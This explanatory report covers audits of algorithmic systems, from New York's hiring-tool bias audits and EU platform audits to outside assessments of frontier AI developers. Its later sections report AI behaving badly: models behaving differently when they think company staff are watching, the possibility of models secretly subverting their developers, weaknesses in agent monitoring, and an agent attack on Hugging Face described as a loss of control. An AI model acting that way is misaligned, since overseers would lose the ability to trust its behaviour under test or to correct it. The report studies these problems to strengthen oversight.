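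The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The city's rules ask for ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example with 600 applicants shows why the combinations matter:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
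|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

If the auditor compared only men with women, she would find that the tool selects 140 of 300 men and 120 of 300 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.86, and US hiring guidelines suggest a closer look when the ratio is below 0.80. The ratio for Black women is far below 0.80.

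The employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 creates no duty to act on a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The published ratio may also be a poor guide to a particular employer's own ratio, because the rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data. Suppose a large employer assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 400 of each. A small one assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 40 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.50. Together they select 440 of 1,100 men and 420 of 1,100 women, so both can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95.

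*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies further gaps in the rules, which do not specify whether the audit must cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how she should interpret what she finds. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for a company that makes software for these audits.

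### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These figures do not mean that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted report uses no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said that employers can in effect opt out by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use even the notices and audits that employers did post.

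In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had examined 32 companies and found one compliance problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to both AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but a gap this large gives little reason for confidence in the city's checks.

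According to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This explains part of the gap, and those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. Public complaints are a poor substitute, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain about it.

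The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, and AI Audits USA cites a study in which DCI and two other firms produced more than half of the published reports. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, a question that a bias audit covers only in small part.

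### Platform audits and the AI Office in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers all the platform's main duties under the Act, from handling complaints to reducing risks to society. The auditor's opinion may be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to report how it has acted on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not, a step that New York's law does not include.

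Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Sara Solarova and colleagues (2026) examined how selected reports dealt with the profiling of minors, the transparency of recommender systems, and advertising based on sensitive data. They found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a rule against targeting children by reading its policies and interviewing staff, but to learn whether the platform follows the rule, she has to open an account as a 15-year-old and record the advertisements. Solarova and colleagues recommend such tests, which researchers already run with their own accounts on Instagram and TikTok.

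The Act also gives outside researchers a right to platform data, which could let them check the auditors' work. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority can request non-public data as well as public posts. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Meta relaxed the follower threshold for its research data in November, so the pressure may have helped. In December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Even when researchers get access, the data can be wrong, as it was in TikTok's research interface in 2024.

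The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over AI models since 2 August 2026. If a provider refuses a demand for documents or access, or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to publish its demands and must protect trade secrets, so outsiders may not hear of a demand unless the Commission or the provider announces it. The AI Office does not need the developer's consent, which is an advantage over the assessments that developers have arranged themselves.

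### Early assessments of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of the most advanced models as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as any customer, and most worked under confidential contracts that varied by developer. They usually tested the model and paid much less attention to how the company made safety decisions.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. In some tests, developers also gave government assessors chains of thought and internal documents. But CAISI depends on voluntary agreements (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026), and the rules the US government uses to vet models are not public. A campaign group obtained 132 pages of records through a request and a lawsuit, but Marcus thought they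 disclosed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

An assessor can also check a developer's argument that its model is safe. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the reasoning. Such a review can find a bad argument, but it depends heavily on the developer's own account of the evidence.

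CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

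OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The pilot gives good evidence that flaws existed in July. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

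### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside assessors the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

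| Assessor | What it will study | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access"; narrower in scope than METR's own proposal |
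| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims:

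1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors would miss most attempts, clean records from internal use tell Apollo little.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers should treat such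 a disclosure as a warning, though they may never learn what the employee said.

Goodfire's work is closer to a technical service than to an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If Goodfire helps to fix a training run and then reports that the run went well, it is partly assessing its own work. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing.

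Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that OpenAI has too much control for the assessments to count as independent, since in many cases the company approves each member of the assessor's team. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the agreements, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The critics are right on this point, because employees do not normally need advance approval for each colleague they talk to. The work had only just begun in November, and its value will depend on what the assessors publish.

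### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion with very different amounts of evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of an advanced AI developer state one of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; chains of thought; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals |
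| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals; training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; all relevant records and staff | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
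| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper's example conclusions show how much the wording should change from level to level. At AAL-1, an auditor might say that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, she might say that records of all the company's computing power confirm that it has not carried out an undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

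Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

The levels differ partly in how far they protect against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but reaches the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor may examine a low-risk public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed it. The public interface may also be secure while the servers holding the weights are not. A thief who copied the weights could then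 run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by the middle of 2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Apollo's agreement resembles AAL-2 in its length and much of its access. However, AAL-2 also requires the auditor to examine how the company makes decisions and to confirm that the models tested are the ones in use. It also assumes a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit, whereas OpenAI has announced four separate projects.

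The top two levels face technical obstacles. Auditors must account for a company's computing power to establish that it has no hidden model, because any large unexplained amount could have gone into training one. Brundage and colleagues call this accounting technically difficult. Auditors also need to examine the internals of every important model without any risk that the weights leak. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one secure system for testing models, but it has so far run only on small models that are not in commercial use. AAL-4 would add cryptographic records of all relevant computing, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

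AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles. It requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. The accreditation scheme and the oversight body were still only proposals when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but describes both dates as uncertain.

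The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the organisations OpenAI later chose, so they have direct experience of what developers let assessors see.

### Who pays and who decides what to publish

In most outside assessments, the assessor depends on the developer for access and sometimes for money. According to California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An assessor that refuses payment still faces this pressure if its future work depends on access.

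Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Evaluators would then depend less on favourable reports to earn their next fee. The fund would not improve evaluators' access unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator and set the terms.

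Brundage and colleagues want to limit the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client. Comparable rules in other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Because so few developers make advanced models, their auditors would find it hard to stay under such a limit. An auditor with six equal clients and no other work would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also take on other work, or that AI might need a higher limit.

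People also disagree about how close assessors should get to the staff they assess. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors mainly need access to people. He also warns that auditors who work and drink with employees find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating assessors and making them wait before taking a job at the company would reduce this risk, but both measures require more qualified people than the field has. Chiodo thinks every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team.

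The right to redact is another point of dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting outside assessors at his company publish their findings, with redactions for security, legal privilege and trade secrets but not to hide bad news. Chiodo objected to any right to redact, and Edwards expects companies to make redaction decisions for political and commercial reasons. A complete ban would be unreasonable, because some details could help an attacker. It would be better for a regulator to receive the full text and check that each redaction fits the agreed grounds.

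### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. They said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

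OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator could also contain information that company rules protect. The dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors, whatever the reason for them, especially when OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview. Written rules on what employees may tell assessors, and a protected way to report problems, would help both sides.

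### The White House accord and California's laws

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI has cited its November agreements as support for that promise. A company can choose its own assessor and, without uniform rules, largely decide how much the assessor sees.

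In 2026 California passed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked an expert group to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful models should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The second question is probably more important, because without a definition, an obligation to admit evaluators could result in a brief visit and a vague report.

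Bauer-Kahan hopes that strong legal requirements will prevent companies from carrying out assessments just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do the minimum when they assess their systems only because a law requires it. New York's experience supports his warning but does not show that strong requirements would fail, because Local Law 144 required little and the city enforced it poorly. In both New York and California, compliance will depend on whether officials can find the companies that should have had an audit. That should be easier in California, because very few companies train the most powerful models, while any employer in New York might be using a hiring tool.

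California has also sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over documents that no assessor working under a voluntary agreement could demand. Those documents would help establish what the company knew, but the court process would be much too slow for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

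### Access and evidence

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluation awareness is another reason outside evaluators need access to models' internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that Apollo, METR and CAISI have lacked both the time and the access for rigorous tests. The case for more access is strong, partly because an assessor with only an ordinary customer account can't examine an unreleased model.

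The opposing concern is that companies and the public may treat access as an achievement in itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Chiodo said that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. Evaluation researchers share the concern about usefulness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as assessors move from single models to groups of agents.

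Embedded assessors may affect what they measure. Krywko describes an August 2026 report by Transluce that models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI company staff. A model might mistake an assessor for an employee if she works on the company's premises with its devices and accounts. If the company offers the model to the public, she could check for this by sending the same requests from an ordinary customer account.

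The case for access first is stronger, because nobody can develop good methods for examining systems they can't reach. But a regulator should give a developer no credit for access alone. When OpenAI announces that four organisations have deep access, the regulator learns something about the company's openness but not yet about its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions and criteria before they see the results. For its third claim, for example, Apollo could state in advance how many records it will read, what would count as an attempted subversion, and how many planted examples its search must find before it treats a clean result as reassuring.
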